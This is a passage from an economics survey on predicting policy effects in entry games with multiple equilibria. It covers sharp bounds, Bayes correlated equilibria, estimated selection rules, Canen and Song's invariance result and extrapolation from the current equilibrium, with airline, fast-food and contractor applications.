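Kline and Tamer prove that their set is sharp, meaning that it contains every distribution of outcomes that the assumptions allow and no others. A distribution is possible if, for some payoffs in the identified set, it gives every group of outcomes a probability no higher than the probability that at least one outcome in the group could occur. The condition has to cover groups as well as single outcomes. For example, a forecast that each firm will be the sole entrant in 40 percent of markets passes the test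 for each firm separately, because the limit for each is 41.7 percent. But the forecast implies a sole entrant in 80 percent of markets, and at most 26/36, or 72.2 percent, can have one. Reporting only a separate range for each outcome would not rule this forecast out.

Sharpness depends on the set of payoffs the analyst starts with. If an estimation method keeps payoffs that the data could have excluded, the predictions will be too wide. The theorem also assumes that the data affect the prediction only through the payoffs. An analyst who is willing to use evidence of how firms selected equilibria in the past may therefore get tighter bounds without contradicting the theorem.

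### Bounds on a change

Policymakers often care more about a policy's effect than about the level of the outcome afterwards. In the two-firm game, the subsidy changes firm 1's probability of entry by 1/9 + (L' - L)/9. With no restriction on L or L', the change lies between 0 and 0.222. If the analyst learns from the data that L was 0.5, meaning that firm 1 entered half of all markets before the subsidy, the change lies between 0.056 and 0.167. Knowing L halves the range, even though the analyst assumes nothing about how L' relates to L.

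In this case, subtracting one pair of bounds from the other gives the correct range for the change. When payoffs are uncertain, subtraction can make the range much too wide. Suppose the analyst knows only that a rival's entry lowers profit by d, which is between 0.5 and 1. With pure strategies, the expected number of entrants is between 1 and 1.139 before the subsidy and between 1.222 and 1.417 after it. Subtracting these bounds gives a change between 0.083 (1.222 - 1.139) and 0.417 (1.417 - 1). But each of these endpoints combines two different values of d, and d is the same before and after the subsidy. For any single d, the change is 1/3 - d/9, so the correct range is 0.222 to 0.278, which is one sixth as wide.

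The remedy is to compute the change itself for each set of payoffs and take the extremes at the end. The same applies to sums. In Kline and Tamer's study of airlines, the average profit of low-cost carriers lies between 0.28 and 0.79 and that of other airlines between 0.39 and 0.95, in units explained below. Adding these bounds would put total profit between 0.67 and 1.74, but they computed the total directly and got a narrower range, 0.78 to 1.46.

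### Airline entry in late 2023

Kline and Tamer's airline study covers routes between the 100 busiest US airports. The study treats low-cost carriers, including Southwest, JetBlue and Spirit, as one player and all other airlines as the second. Payoffs depend on the populations of the two cities and on how many destinations a player already serves from the two airports. The predictions are for low to mid-sized markets, between the 25th and 50th percentiles of size.

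They computed five counterfactuals: one that changes nothing, two that each remove one player, and two that each make entry more profitable for one player. The table shows the estimated ranges under correlated equilibrium. All figures except those in the last column are percentages of markets.

| Counterfactual | No service | Both players serve | Low-cost carriers serve | Other airlines serve | Average number of players |
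|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed in the data | 16.1 | 39.4 | 43.5 | 79.9 | 1.23 |
| Nothing changes | 6.2 to 25.9 | 27.0 to 52.4 | 34.8 to 61.0 | 61.3 to 89.3 | 1.05 to 1.43 |
| Other airlines removed | 23.6 to 64.0 | 0 | 36.0 to 76.4 | 0 | 0.36 to 0.76 |
| Low-cost carriers removed | 9.3 to 34.7 | 0 | 0 | 65.3 to 90.7 | 0.65 to 0.91 |
| Low-cost entry more profitable | 3.0 to 17.4 | 40.0 to 71.4 | 58.1 to 84.5 | 58.7 to 88.9 | 1.25 to 1.66 |
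| Other airlines' entry more profitable | 1.4 to 12.1 | 32.8 to 57.8 | 33.3 to 60.6 | 85.9 to 98.2 | 1.24 to 1.55 |

In the benchmark row, where nothing changes, many standard models would reproduce the observed figures, but this one gives a range of almost 20 percentage points for the share of markets without service. The observed values all fall inside their ranges. Allowing for sampling error widens the range for markets without service only slightly, to between 5.4 and 26.1 percent, so data on more routes of the same kind would hardly help narrow it. A theory of equilibrium selection would not remove all of the width, because uncertainty about payoffs keeps the ranges wide even in the two rows where only one player remains.

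Some conclusions hold despite this uncertainty. Without the other airlines, the share of unserved markets would be at least 7.5 points higher than the observed 16.1 percent. Without the low-cost carriers, it might not rise at all. Kline and Tamer infer that other airlines would move into markets the low-cost carriers had left, while low-cost carriers might be unable to do the reverse. Their interpretation is reasonable, but the two ranges overlap between 23.6 and 34.7 percent, so the table alone doesn't establish which removal would leave more markets unserved. Establishing that would require comparing the two removals at each set of payoffs.

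A subsidy that makes entry more profitable for the other airlines lowers the share of unserved markets by at least 4 percentage points. The same subsidy for low-cost carriers may leave that share unchanged, but it reduces the share of markets served only by the other airlines from 40.5 percent in the data to between 6.7 and 30.7 percent.

Kline and Tamer scale profits so that each player's highest possible average without its competitor is 1. With competition, low-cost carriers earn at most 0.79 and other airlines at most 0.95. Kline and Tamer read this as some evidence that competition hurts low-cost carriers more. The lower bounds give little support to this reading, because competition reduces them by about a tenth for both players, from 0.31 to 0.28 for low-cost carriers and from 0.44 to 0.39 for other airlines.

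Low-cost carriers must earn a profit of at least 0.5 in 17.8 percent of individual markets and could do so in 48.0 percent. With the other airlines removed, these shares rise to 19.8 and 60.3 percent.

### Bounding the outcome directly

Kline and Tamer's procedure starts from estimated payoffs. Gu, Russell and Stringham (2022) go from the data to the prediction without estimating payoffs first. As Kline and Tamer describe Gu, Russell and Stringham's method, it divides the possible values of the shocks into a finite number of groups and bounds some counterfactual outcomes directly, which also makes the computation easier.

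The two-firm game shows why a finite number of groups can be enough. Suppose population growth adds 0.5 to each firm's v, the same amount as the subsidy. To predict the effect, the analyst needs to know only whether each firm's original v was below -0.5, between -0.5 and 0, between 0 and 0.5, between 0.5 and 1, or above 1. All values of v within an interval give the firm the same best responses before the change, and the same best responses after it. With two firms there are 25 combinations of intervals, and the unknowns are the share of markets in each combination and the selection rule where there are several equilibria.

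This approach also makes it easy to drop assumptions about the distribution of shocks. Suppose the analyst no longer assumes that v is uniform, but observes that no firm enters in 1/9 of markets. Both values must be below 0 in those markets, but the analyst can't tell from the data how often both are below -0.5. After the change, the share of markets without any firm could therefore be between 0 and 1/9, or 11.1 percent. Assuming a uniform distribution narrowed this range to a single value, 2.8 percent.

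The direct approach covers fewer questions. According to Kline and Tamer, it handles averages of players' actions but not profits or welfare, and it cannot handle policies that change the payoff function, such as subsidies. Its framework also doesn't include randomized strategies.

### When the analyst does not know what the players know

Firms may know less than they do in the two-firm example, and the analyst usually can't observe how much. A Bayes correlated equilibrium covers every possibility at once. It is a joint distribution φ of actions and payoff conditions w, such as the state of demand. For every player i, every action aᵢ that the player might take, and every alternative a'ᵢ, it has to satisfy

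Σ φ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, w) × [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, w) - uᵢ(a'ᵢ, a₋ᵢ, w)] ≥ 0,

where a₋ᵢ stands for the other players' actions, uᵢ is player i's payoff, and the sum runs over all a₋ᵢ and w. In words, a player who is told to take action aᵢ, and knows nothing else, would not gain on average by switching to a'ᵢ. Ordinary correlated equilibrium has the same condition without the sum over w, because there the players know w. A distribution satisfies the condition exactly when it could result from a Nash equilibrium under some assumption about what the players know.

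Bergemann and colleagues use this concept for prediction by constructing a "linked game", in which the players play the old game and the new one at the same time, with the same information, and receive the sum of the two payoffs. The analyst looks for Bayes correlated equilibria of the linked game in which behavior in the old game matches the data. Behavior in the new game in each of these equilibria is a possible prediction. Players might be informed in infinitely many ways, but Bergemann and colleagues show that a finite number of linear inequalities describes all the predictions, as long as the games have finitely many players, actions and payoff conditions.

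One of their examples has a single player, so the only uncertainty is about that player's information. Suppose a market is good or bad with equal probability, and a firm that enters earns 1 in a good market and loses 1 in a bad one. In the data, the firm chooses correctly three quarters of the time in both kinds of market. It may have a forecast that is always 75 percent reliable, or it may know the truth half the time and otherwise know nothing and toss a coin.

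Now suppose the firm receives 0.4 for entering. If it has the 75 percent forecast, it keeps following the forecast, because entering after a bad one would still lose 0.1 on average. It enters half the time and earns 0.45 on average. If it instead sometimes knows nothing, it now enters whenever that happens, so it enters three quarters of the time and earns 0.55 on average. These two cases give the lowest and highest average profit consistent with the data.

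The assumption that information stays the same can fail even when a policy does not concern disclosure. Canen and Song argue that announcing a policy can create new signals, through media reports and studies of its effects. If firms learn about their markets or rivals from these signals, past behavior is a weaker guide to what they will know when they next decide, and bounds that hold information fixed may be too narrow.

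### Burger restaurants in food deserts

Magnolfi and Roncoroni used Bayes correlated equilibrium to estimate entry games without assuming how an equilibrium is selected or exactly what the players know. *Stable Outcomes and Information in Games* (Koh, 2023) builds on their work with a stricter concept, Bayes stable equilibrium, for markets where firms can see each other's actions and react. In a Bayes correlated equilibrium, Burger King might open a restaurant expecting McDonald's to stay away, find a McDonald's next door, and regret its decision. Bayes stable equilibrium rules this out because it requires that no firm wants to change its action after seeing what all the others did and learning from it. For example, Burger King may learn from the presence of a McDonald's that the location is good.

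Koh estimated the model with data on about 55,000 urban neighborhoods in the United States, and found that the results depend heavily on assumptions about information:

- If he assumed nothing about what the chains know, he could not even determine whether a competitor's presence lowers profits.
- If he assumed that each chain knows at least its own profit shock, no payoffs fitted the data. Some part of the model must then be wrong, and Koh suspects the assumption about information.
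- If he assumed that McDonald's knows its own shock while Burger King may know nothing about its own, the estimates were informative. Koh finds this plausible because competitors are known to rely on McDonald's market research.

He used the last version to study 185 Mississippi neighborhoods that the US government classifies as food deserts, meaning low-income areas with few supermarkets nearby. The policy improves access to supermarkets, which compete with fast food. The next table compares the bounds under the two concepts.

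| Outcome | Data | Stable equilibrium, before | Stable equilibrium, after | Correlated equilibrium, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of chains | 0.47 | 0.28 to 1.01 | 0.15 to 0.79 | 0.03 to 1.17 |
| McDonald's is present | 0.30 | 0.11 to 0.32 | 0.04 to 0.23 | 0.00 to 0.67 |
| Burger King is present | 0.17 | 0.00 to 0.84 | 0.00 to 0.72 | 0.00 to 1.00 |
| Neither is present | 0.64 | 0.15 to 0.74 | 0.28 to 0.85 | 0.00 to 0.97 |

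Bayes correlated equilibrium rules out nothing for Burger King. Under the stricter concept, the probability that a neighborhood has a McDonald's falls by at least 0.07, from the observed 0.30 to at most 0.23. Koh reaches this conclusion without assuming a selection rule. But the 0.30 is a frequency from only 185 neighborhoods, so if we treat them as a sample, chance alone could easily move it by 0.03. The expected number of chains could rise or fall by as much as 0.32.

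The additional precision depends on assuming that firms can revise their decisions cheaply. As evidence that outcomes are stable, Koh reports that 95 percent of neighborhoods with a McDonald's still had one three years later. For Burger King, the figure was 92 percent. But high closing costs would produce the same pattern. If a restaurant stays open only because closing it is expensive, its presence doesn't show that the owner would choose that location again.

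### How useful wide bounds are

Bounds like these are often too wide to settle a policy question. Suppose a transport department must choose between the two airline subsidies because it can afford only one, and it wants to leave as few markets as possible without service. The share of markets without service would be between 3.0 and 17.4 percent if it supports low-cost carriers and between 1.4 and 12.1 percent if it supports the others. These ranges overlap so much that the department can't use them to rank the subsidies.

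Defenders reply that the width of the bounds shows how much the assumptions leave undetermined. An analyst who picks one equilibrium gets a single number, but that number is only as reliable as the reason for picking that equilibrium. Kline and Tamer regard uncertainty about what others will do as a fundamental property of situations with several decision makers rather than a defect of the method. Koh adds that researchers who prefer stronger assumptions can use the bounds to check whether their results depend on those assumptions.

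This reply is a convincing defense of reporting the bounds, but it doesn't imply that every value between them is equally plausible. In the two-shop example, the bounds allow the expected number of entrants to fall from 1.111 to 0.978 after a subsidy. It would fall that far only if every pair of shops in a disputed market switched from the equilibrium that such pairs had always played to one that is worse for both shops.

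But the worse equilibrium does exist, and data on behavior can't rule it out. *An ordinal approach to the empirical analysis of games* (Lazzati, Quah and Shirai, 2023) distinguishes the share of markets in which a combination of actions is an equilibrium from the share in which players choose it, and shows how to bound the first share. In the example of the two shops, staying out together is an equilibrium in 44 percent of markets before the subsidy, but both shops stay out in only 33 percent. Looking only at how often they both stay out would therefore underestimate how many markets could end up empty if each shop came to expect the other to stay out.

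The best way to narrow the bounds depends on why they are wide. If the width comes from uncertainty about payoffs, as much of it does in the airline study, better data on costs or demand will help. In the example with an unknown effect of competition, an analyst who learned that d is exactly 1 would know that the subsidy adds 0.222 entrants, even without knowing how equilibria are selected.

Stronger assumptions about the form of the payoffs also narrow the bounds, but they can be wrong. Lazzati and colleagues assume only that entry becomes more attractive to a firm when conditions improve and less attractive when its rival enters. In their example, two market characteristics each make entry more profitable for firm 2. Raising the first increases the probability that both firms enter from 2/12 to 4/12, while raising the second increases it only to 3/12, so the first appears to matter more.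 But raising the first lowers the probability that neither firm enters from 3/12 to 2/12, while raising the second lowers it to 1/12, so here the second appears to matter more. The usual linear payoff function can't explain both results because it gives each characteristic a single fixed effect. The weaker assumptions can, because they allow the effect to differ from market to market. The linear model would give more precise predictions, but these data contradict its payoff function.

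Analysts can also restrict the kinds of equilibrium they allow. Ruling out randomization reduces the range for the expected number of entrants to a single value, but it does not narrow the range for firm 1's probability of entry. When payoffs are already known, narrowing that range requires information about which firm enters disputed markets. Canen and Song get this information from past behavior by assuming the invariance condition, under which selection at given payoffs stays the same after the change if the available equilibrium actions stay the same.

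## Carrying observed selection over to the new game

If firm 1 entered half of all markets before the subsidy, its share of the disputed markets, L, was 0.5. To use L to predict what happens after the subsidy, the analyst must assume something about how it relates to the new share, L'. Some assumptions specify exactly which equilibrium players reach. Others require only that players select an equilibrium in the same way before and after the subsidy, and the analyst infers the selection rule from the data.

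### Assuming that players always reach a particular equilibrium

The most specific assumption is that players always choose one particular equilibrium. The analyst uses this assumption both to estimate payoffs and to predict behavior, as Jia did with the equilibrium most profitable for Kmart. Each draw of the shocks then leads to a single outcome, so the analyst can simulate any policy. Jia concluded, for example, that subsidies to the chains or to small retailers would probably do little to increase the number of firms or retail employment.

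The reason for choosing an equilibrium may stop applying. One argument for Kmart's preferred equilibrium is that an established retailer, Kresge, opened the first Kmart, while Wal-Mart started from scratch and grew slowly at first. But Wal-Mart overtook Kmart as the largest discounter in 1991, in the middle of the period Jia studied. Jia found that Kmart's presence hurt Wal-Mart's profits much more in 1988 than in 1997, while Wal-Mart's presence hurt Kmart's profits more in 1997. If the stronger chain gets the disputed towns, the equilibrium that fits 1988 may not fit 1997.

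Another common choice is the equilibrium that is best for every player. In the two-shop example, both shops then enter whenever that is an equilibrium, so M is 1. In the entry game, this rule doesn't determine which firm enters, because each firm prefers to be the sole entrant. It only rules out the equilibrium in which both randomize.

If the analyst knows the payoffs, past behavior can refute these assumptions. For example, if firm 1 always got the disputed markets, it would enter 55.6 percent of all markets, so an observed rate of 50 percent rules out that assumption. If the payoffs are unknown, the assumption may instead determine what the analyst infers about them. In Jovanovic's example, where both people take part in 25 percent of pairs, an analyst who assumes that pairs always reach the better equilibrium will infer that θ is 0.5 and predict that the participation campaign has no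 effect. If θ were really 0.8, the analyst could not tell from the data.

Some researchers allow more than one equilibrium, but only a few. Jia describes a study of banks adopting an electronic payment system, in which Ackerberg and Gowrisankaran assumed that each network of banks was in one of the two extreme equilibria with a certain probability. This assumption suits games in which players encourage each other, but it excludes the equilibria in between.

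### Estimating the selection rule

Bajari, Hong and Ryan (2010), in *Identification and Estimation of a Discrete Game of Complete Information*, estimated a selection rule together with the payoffs. Their rule gives each equilibrium g a score based on its features, and the probability that players select it is

s(g) = exp(β · z(g)) / Σ exp(β · z(h)),

where the sum runs over all equilibria h of the game. The vector z(g) lists the features, such as whether the equilibrium is in pure strategies, whether it maximizes total payoffs, and whether it is Pareto dominated, meaning that another equilibrium is better for someone and worse for nobody. The weights β come from the data. A positive weight on total payoffs, for instance, means that players are more likely to choose the equilibrium that maximizes them.

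The entry game with v at 0.4 and 0.7 has three equilibria. Suppose the weight is 1 for maximizing total payoffs, -1 for being dominated, and 0 for using pure strategies. The equilibrium in which firm 2 enters alone scores 1 because it has the highest total payoff, 0.7. The one in which firm 1 enters alone scores 0. The mixed equilibrium scores -1 because both firms earn zero on average, and each of the other two equilibria would make one firm better off without hurting its rival. The formula gives probabilities of 66.5 percent for firm 2 alone, 24.5 percent for firm 1 alone, and 9.0 percent for the mixed equilibrium.

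The probabilities can change even when this rule is held fixed. If the government pays 0.4 to firm 1 only, firm 1 would earn 0.8 as sole entrant, more than firm 2's 0.7. The two pure equilibria swap scores, and the probability that firm 1 enters alone rises from 24.5 to 66.5 percent. If the government instead pays both firms 0.1, the ranking and all three probabilities stay the same.

To separate selection from payoffs, the analyst needs something that affects one player's payoff but not the others'. In Jovanovic's example, suppose one person in some pairs is paid enough to always take part. The other will then take part whenever doing so costs less than θ, which happens with probability θ. The analyst can tell from these partners' participation rate whether θ is 0.5 or 0.8, and can then work out from the original 25 percent how often pairs choose the better equilibrium. Bajari and colleagues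 suggest using a firm's own costs, which don't usually affect its rivals' profits directly. For big retailers, one such factor is the distance to the firm's headquarters or distribution center.

The payment in this example is large enough to settle one player's decision. Bajari and colleagues call the general argument identification at infinity because it relies on extreme values of the observed factors. They also show that less extreme variation can be enough to identify both payoffs and selection locally, meaning that no nearby values would fit equally well, though distant ones might. An earlier version, Bajari, Hong and Ryan's *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Games of Complete Information* (2004), requires restrictions on how observed factors influence equilibrium selection as well as payoffs. If a contractor's distance from a project also affected which equilibrium the firms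 expected, the analyst could confuse that effect with an effect on profit.

Bajari and colleagues (2010) applied their method to contractors deciding whether to bid on highway repairs in California. They found that an equilibrium was more likely to occur if it maximized joint profits, was not dominated, had a higher Nash product, or used mixed strategies. The Nash product is the product of the players' gains, and it is larger when they share those gains more evenly. The finding on mixed strategies is evidence against allowing only pure strategies, as many studies do. In the two-firm entry game, the mixed equilibrium is also dominated, so one trait makes it more likely and the other makes it less likely. An analyst would need the sizes of the weights on these traits to know which matters more.

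California's contractors are a favorable case for treating selection as a stable property of an industry. They repeatedly decide whether to bid on precisely described projects of fixed length, and earlier commitments had little effect on their decisions. But antitrust law forbids them to communicate before bidding. If a new rule let them submit joint bids or discuss their plans, they might become better at reaching the equilibrium with the highest joint profit, in which case the estimated weights would no longer apply.

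The rule also depends on which features the analyst included. Suppose the contractor that last worked on a stretch of road usually bids on the next repair, and the others stay away. If past work isn't among the features, its effect will be absorbed into the weights on features correlated with it. Those weights may fit the old data well but predict poorly for roads nobody has repaired before.

Estimation requires finding every equilibrium because the formula divides by a sum over all of them. In 2010, this took Bajari and colleagues up to 20 minutes of computing time for a single game with five players and two actions each. To save time, they reweighted games they had already solved instead of solving new ones for each trial value of the parameters. In their simulations, a full set of estimates took less than a day.

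### Assuming that selection depends only on payoffs

A more general assumption drops the list of features and the formula, and lets selection depend on payoffs in any way, but on nothing else. *Identification of Games of Incomplete Information with Multiple Equilibria and Unobserved Heterogeneity* (Aguirregabiria and Mira, 2019) uses an assumption of this kind. Chance events that don't affect payoffs can still decide which equilibrium players reach in a given market, as long as the probability of each equilibrium depends only on payoffs.

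In the two-firm example, this assumption is enough for a prediction. Counting any subsidy, a firm in the disputed cell is equally likely to earn any amount from 0 to 1 as sole entrant, both before and after the subsidy is introduced. If selection depends only on payoffs, the average over the cell can't change, so L' equals L. With L = 0.5, firm 1 enters 61.1 percent of markets after the subsidy.

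This works because v is uniform. In most games, a policy also changes how payoffs are distributed within the multiplicity region. The analyst then needs to know how selection varies with payoffs, not just its average, which requires much more data.

The assumption fails if players treat one source of profit differently from another. Suppose firms leave a disputed market to the one with lower costs and don't count subsidies as a legitimate advantage. Before any subsidy, the firm with lower costs also has the higher profit, so this convention produces the same data as one based on profit, and L is 0.5 under both. Then suppose the government pays 0.5 to firm 2 only. Under the convention based on profit, firm 1 still gets half the disputed markets and enters 44.4 percent of all markets. Under the convention based on costs, firm 1 gets 87.5 percent of the disputed markets and enters 48.6 percent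 of all markets. Its share of disputed markets is higher because firm 2 often needs the subsidy to break even.

### Canen and Song's result

If firms in other places already receive such a subsidy, the analyst can observe which convention they follow. To predict behavior in the changed game from behavior in those places, Canen and Song build on decomposition methods, which labor economists use to estimate, for example, how much women would earn if they had the same work experience as men. The researcher keeps the observed relationship between experience and wages and changes only the experience. Canen and Song prove that this approach gives the right answer in a game under four conditions, even though a policy that changes one player's payoff changes everyone's best response.

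Let x be an observed factor that affects payoffs, such as the subsidy, and let ε stand for everything about payoffs that the analyst doesn't observe. Let m(x) be the average outcome before the policy in markets where the factor equals x. Statisticians call m a regression. The policy changes the factor in a market from x to x'. By the general formula for predictions, the probability of outcome y after the change is

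average over ε of Σ s'(g | x', ε) × q(y | g, x', ε),

where s' is the selection rule after the policy and the average covers the values of ε found in markets that started at x.

The first condition is that the policy changes only x and that players observe x. Firms in the changed market then face the same game as firms that already had x' and the same ε. The list of possible equilibria g and the probabilities q are therefore the same.

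The second is the invariance condition. Since the available equilibrium actions are the same, players select among them as they did before, and we can replace s' with the old rule s. The analyst doesn't need to know s. The rule can favor the older brand, or treat a subsidized firm differently from an unsubsidized one, as long as it did the same in the markets that already had x'.

The third condition is that ε is independent of x, so markets that started at x have the same mix of unobserved factors as markets that started at x'. The formula then becomes m(x'), the average outcome in markets that had x' before the policy.

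The fourth condition is that some markets had x' before the policy, so that the analyst can measure m(x'). The overall prediction is the average of m(x') over all the markets the policy affects. Estimating payoffs, solving for the equilibria and applying the true selection rule would give the same prediction, but the analyst doesn't need to do any of this or even know how many equilibria there are.

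The method can predict only outcomes that appear in the data. For example, it can predict how often firm 1 enters, because the analyst observes entry in the subsidized markets, but it can predict firm 1's profit only if profit was also recorded in those markets.

### Why players must observe the factor

The first condition matters even in games with only one equilibrium. Suppose each firm knows only its own v, which is again uniform from -1 to 2. A firm enters if its v is higher than its expected loss from competition, which equals the probability that its rival enters. In equilibrium, each firm enters with probability 0.5.

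A few firms have costs that are lower by 0.5, but their rivals don't know this and still expect them to enter half the time. In markets where both firms happen to have these low costs, each enters with probability 0.667. A publicly announced subsidy of 0.5 is worth the same amount to each firm, but each also knows that its rival is more likely to enter. This discourages both, so each enters with probability 0.625. An analyst who used 0.667 to predict the effect of the subsidy would overstate entry, because that figure comes from markets where neither firm knew its rival's costs were lower.

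### The two-firm example with comparison markets

In the earlier game, where both firms know both values of v, some comparable markets might already have the subsidy of 0.5. If firm 1 is the entrant in half of the disputed markets there, it enters 5/9 + 0.5/9 = 61.1 percent of all the subsidized markets, so the prediction for the other markets is also 61.1 percent. The analyst needs only this observed frequency, not the distribution of v, the loss from competition, or which markets are disputed.

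If selection in the newly subsidized markets turns out to be L' instead of L, the error is

(1/9) × |L' - L|.

With L = 0.5, the error is at most 0.056, because L' lies between 0 and 1 and only 1/9 of markets are disputed. In a general game, the error is the average over w of Σ [s'(g | w) - s(g | w)] × q(y | g, w). It is small if few markets have several equilibria, if selection changes little, or if the outcome is similar in every equilibrium. It is zero for the number of entrants in pure strategies.

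An error that is small compared with the level of an outcome can be large compared with the effect of a policy. Suppose the government subsidizes only firm 2, again by 0.5. Firm 1 is then certain to enter in 7/18 of markets, and its total probability of entry is 7/18 + L'/9. If L' stays at 0.5, that probability falls from 50 percent to 44.4 percent. But the subsidy might lead firms to expect firm 2 to enter the disputed markets. If firm 2 gets all of them, firm 1's probability of entry falls to 38.9 percent, and firm 1 loses twice as many markets as the analyst predicted. The table gives firm 1's probability of entry under this and other changes in selection.

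| Who enters disputed markets after the policy | Both firms subsidized | Only firm 2 subsidized |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm half the time, as before | 0.611 | 0.444 |
| Always firm 2 | 0.556 | 0.389 |
| Always firm 1 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| The firm with lower costs | 0.611 | 0.486 |

When only firm 2 receives the subsidy, firm 1's loss could be anything from zero to twice the predicted amount.

Shifts in selection change totals more when players encourage each other. In the two-shop game, the shops in a disputed market either both enter or both stay out, so the error in the expected number of entrants is (2/9) × |M' - M|. If M was 0.5, the error can reach 0.111, more than the 0.089 that the subsidy of 0.1 adds when selection doesn't change.

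### When subsidized markets differ in other ways

Governments rarely hand out subsidies at random. Suppose they gave the existing ones to markets with poor prospects, where v ran from -1.5 to 1.5 instead of from -1 to 2. The subsidy of 0.5 makes up the difference, so firm 1 enters half of these markets, the same share as in markets without a subsidy. The subsidy would raise firm 1's entry in the unsubsidized markets from 50 to 61.1 percent, but an analyst who compares the two groups will conclude that it has no effect.

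The error here is 0.111, twice the largest error that a change in equilibrium selection could cause. The same bias would appear in a study of a single firm, where there is no game. An analyst who uses Canen and Song's result should therefore worry about how the comparison markets got their subsidy at least as much as about invariance. Comparing only markets with similar populations, incomes and distances from depots helps, because the unobserved factors then have to be independent of the subsidy only within each group. But this won't remove the bias if officials also based the subsidy on information that the analyst doesn't have.

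### Values that no market has had before

If the policy moves some markets to values of x outside the data, Canen and Song's approach gives bounds. The analyst predicts the covered markets from the regression and lets the outcome in the others take any possible value. For a probability, the lower bound is

share of markets covered × average of m(x') in those markets,

and the upper bound adds the share of markets not covered.

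Suppose the government pays 0.5 in 80 percent of markets and 1 in the other 20 percent, and nobody has ever received a subsidy of 1. The markets that receive 0.5 contribute 0.8 × 0.611 = 0.489 to Firm 1's overall probability of entry, which is therefore between 0.489 and 0.689.

Knowing the payoffs narrows the range. With a subsidy of 1, no firm loses money as sole entrant, and firm 1 enters for certain in two thirds of such markets. The other outcomes depend on its rival, so firm 1's probability of entry is between 0.667 and 0.778 under any selection rule with pure strategies. Using this range for the 20 percent and the regression for the rest gives an overall range of 0.622 to 0.644, about a ninth as wide as before. An analyst with both payoff estimates and comparison markets can thus use each where it is stronger. The analyst could also assume that selection changes continuously with payoffs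 and extrapolate from the nearest values in the data.

### How believable invariance is

Invariance is most plausible when a government extends a familiar policy to new places where the same firms compete. Suppose two supermarket chains face each other in hundreds of towns, and one region has subsidized new stores for years. Managers at both chains know what happens there when a town can support only one store. When the next region adopts the subsidy, they are likely to use that experience to predict what the rival will do.

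Economists often defend invariance by saying that the change is small. A small change is less likely to move markets outside the data, and it gives firms less reason to rethink how they deal with each other. The theorem doesn't depend directly on size, though, and applies to a large subsidy as well if enough markets already have one. Even a small payment can change what firms expect if it is announced prominently, which is Myerson's point about attention. If a minister presents the policy as help for firm 2, both firms may start to expect firm 2 in every disputed market.

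History can also break invariance even when expectations about the policy don't change. Suppose firm 1 gets every disputed market unless firm 2 is already there. In markets that had the subsidy before either firm arrived, firm 1 wins every dispute and enters 66.7 percent of all markets. When the government introduces the subsidy in markets where the firms are already competing, firm 2 is the incumbent in a quarter of the markets that become disputed, because firm 1 would have lost money there without the subsidy. Firm 1 therefore enters 63.9 percent of all markets in this group. The two groups have the same payoffs and equilibria, but differ in whether the subsidy came before or after the firms.

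If governments introduced the subsidy at different times, an analyst can check for this by comparing markets that recently gained it with markets that have had it from the start. Under the theorem's conditions, the two groups should have the same average outcomes. The check isn't very powerful, though. Detecting the gap between 63.9 and 66.7 percent at the usual standard of two standard errors would take about 2,300 markets in each group. A gap this small may not matter to a transport department, but it might matter to firm 1.

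New firms are more likely than new payments to change how an equilibrium is selected. Two incumbents may have an understanding about which of them opens in which markets, and a newcomer doesn't share it. Even if the newcomer replaces one of them and has the same costs, so that the payoffs don't change, there is no reason to expect it to stay out of the markets its predecessor left to the rival.

Assuming that equilibrium selection stays the same is a reasonable starting point when extending an existing subsidy, tax or entry rule among firms that know one another. It is a weak basis for predicting the first months of a program that is new or is meant to change what players expect of each other. In those cases, the analyst can still base the central prediction on the comparison markets, but should also report how much that prediction would change if selection changed completely.

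### Changes that the result doesn't cover

The theorem covers policies that change the value of an observed payoff factor. Repealing a restriction can qualify, because we can observe what happens in places without it. Canen and Song used the theorem to study the repeal of the Wright Amendment, a US law that limited flights from a Dallas airport.

The result doesn't generally apply to a policy that removes an action, such as a ban on large stores, because the available equilibrium actions change. One could describe the ban as a fee so high that nobody would pay it, and the result would then apply if other towns already charged such a fee. If no other towns do, the bounds for the affected towns run from the lowest possible outcome to the highest.

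Adding or removing a player also creates a different game, so markets where firm 2 chose to stay out can't be used to predict behavior in markets where a regulator bars firm 2.

Mergers change who makes the decisions. If firms 1 and 2 merge in the example without a subsidy, and their profits and costs stay the same, the new owner will never open both stores in the same market. The second store would earn at most 2 on its own, and competition between the stores would reduce their combined profit by 2. Before the merger, both firms entered in 11.1 percent of markets, but they decided separately, so the regression gives the wrong prediction for a single owner. The owner's choice can be predicted correctly from payoffs without any assumption about selection, because only one decision maker is left.

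## Following an equilibrium through continuity or learning

An analyst without comparison markets still knows what the players are doing now, which can help predict which equilibrium they will reach. If fuel costs rise by 1 percent, airlines that have settled into a pattern of routes are unlikely to rearrange all of them. The analyst can therefore follow the current equilibrium as payoffs move gradually from their old values to the new ones. The analyst can also simulate how players would revise their actions, starting from what they do today, until nobody wants to change.

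### Extrapolating from the current equilibrium

Aguirregabiria developed the first approach. Let t be the parameters of the game, such as the size of a subsidy, and let P be the probabilities that players take each action. F(t, P) gives the probabilities that they would take each action if they expected everyone to behave according to P. In equilibrium these expectations are correct, so P = F(t, P).

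The main assumption is that the equilibrium the players select changes smoothly as t moves from its old value to its new one. If they are in the equilibrium with the most entry, a slight change in costs doesn't make them jump to one with much less entry. The analyst doesn't need to know why they selected that equilibrium. F must also be smooth, which excludes the two-firm game with known profits, where a firm's best response switches abruptly from staying out to entering. F is usually smooth when each player has a private shock, because a small change in payoffs then changes the decisions of only a few types of player.

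A small change in t affects behavior directly, through payoffs, and indirectly, because players respond to changes in what the others do:

dP/dt = dF/dt + (dF/dP)(dP/dt).

Solving for dP/dt gives

dP/dt = (I - dF/dP)⁻¹ dF/dt,

where I is the identity matrix. Mathematicians call this result the implicit function theorem. The right-hand side contains only derivatives of F at the old equilibrium, so the analyst can compute it from estimated payoffs without knowing the selection rule. Multiplying dP/dt by the change in t and adding the result to P gives a linear forecast of the new equilibrium.

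We can check the formula on the entry game in which each firm knows only its own v. There, a subsidy of 0.5 raised each firm's probability of entry, p, from 0.5 to 0.625. With a subsidy of s, the equilibrium condition is p = (2 + s - p)/3. The derivative of the right-hand side is 1/3 with respect to s and -1/3 with respect to p, so dp/ds is (1/3)/(1 + 1/3) = 0.25. The linear forecast is therefore 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.625, which matches the actual change exactly because F is a straight line here.

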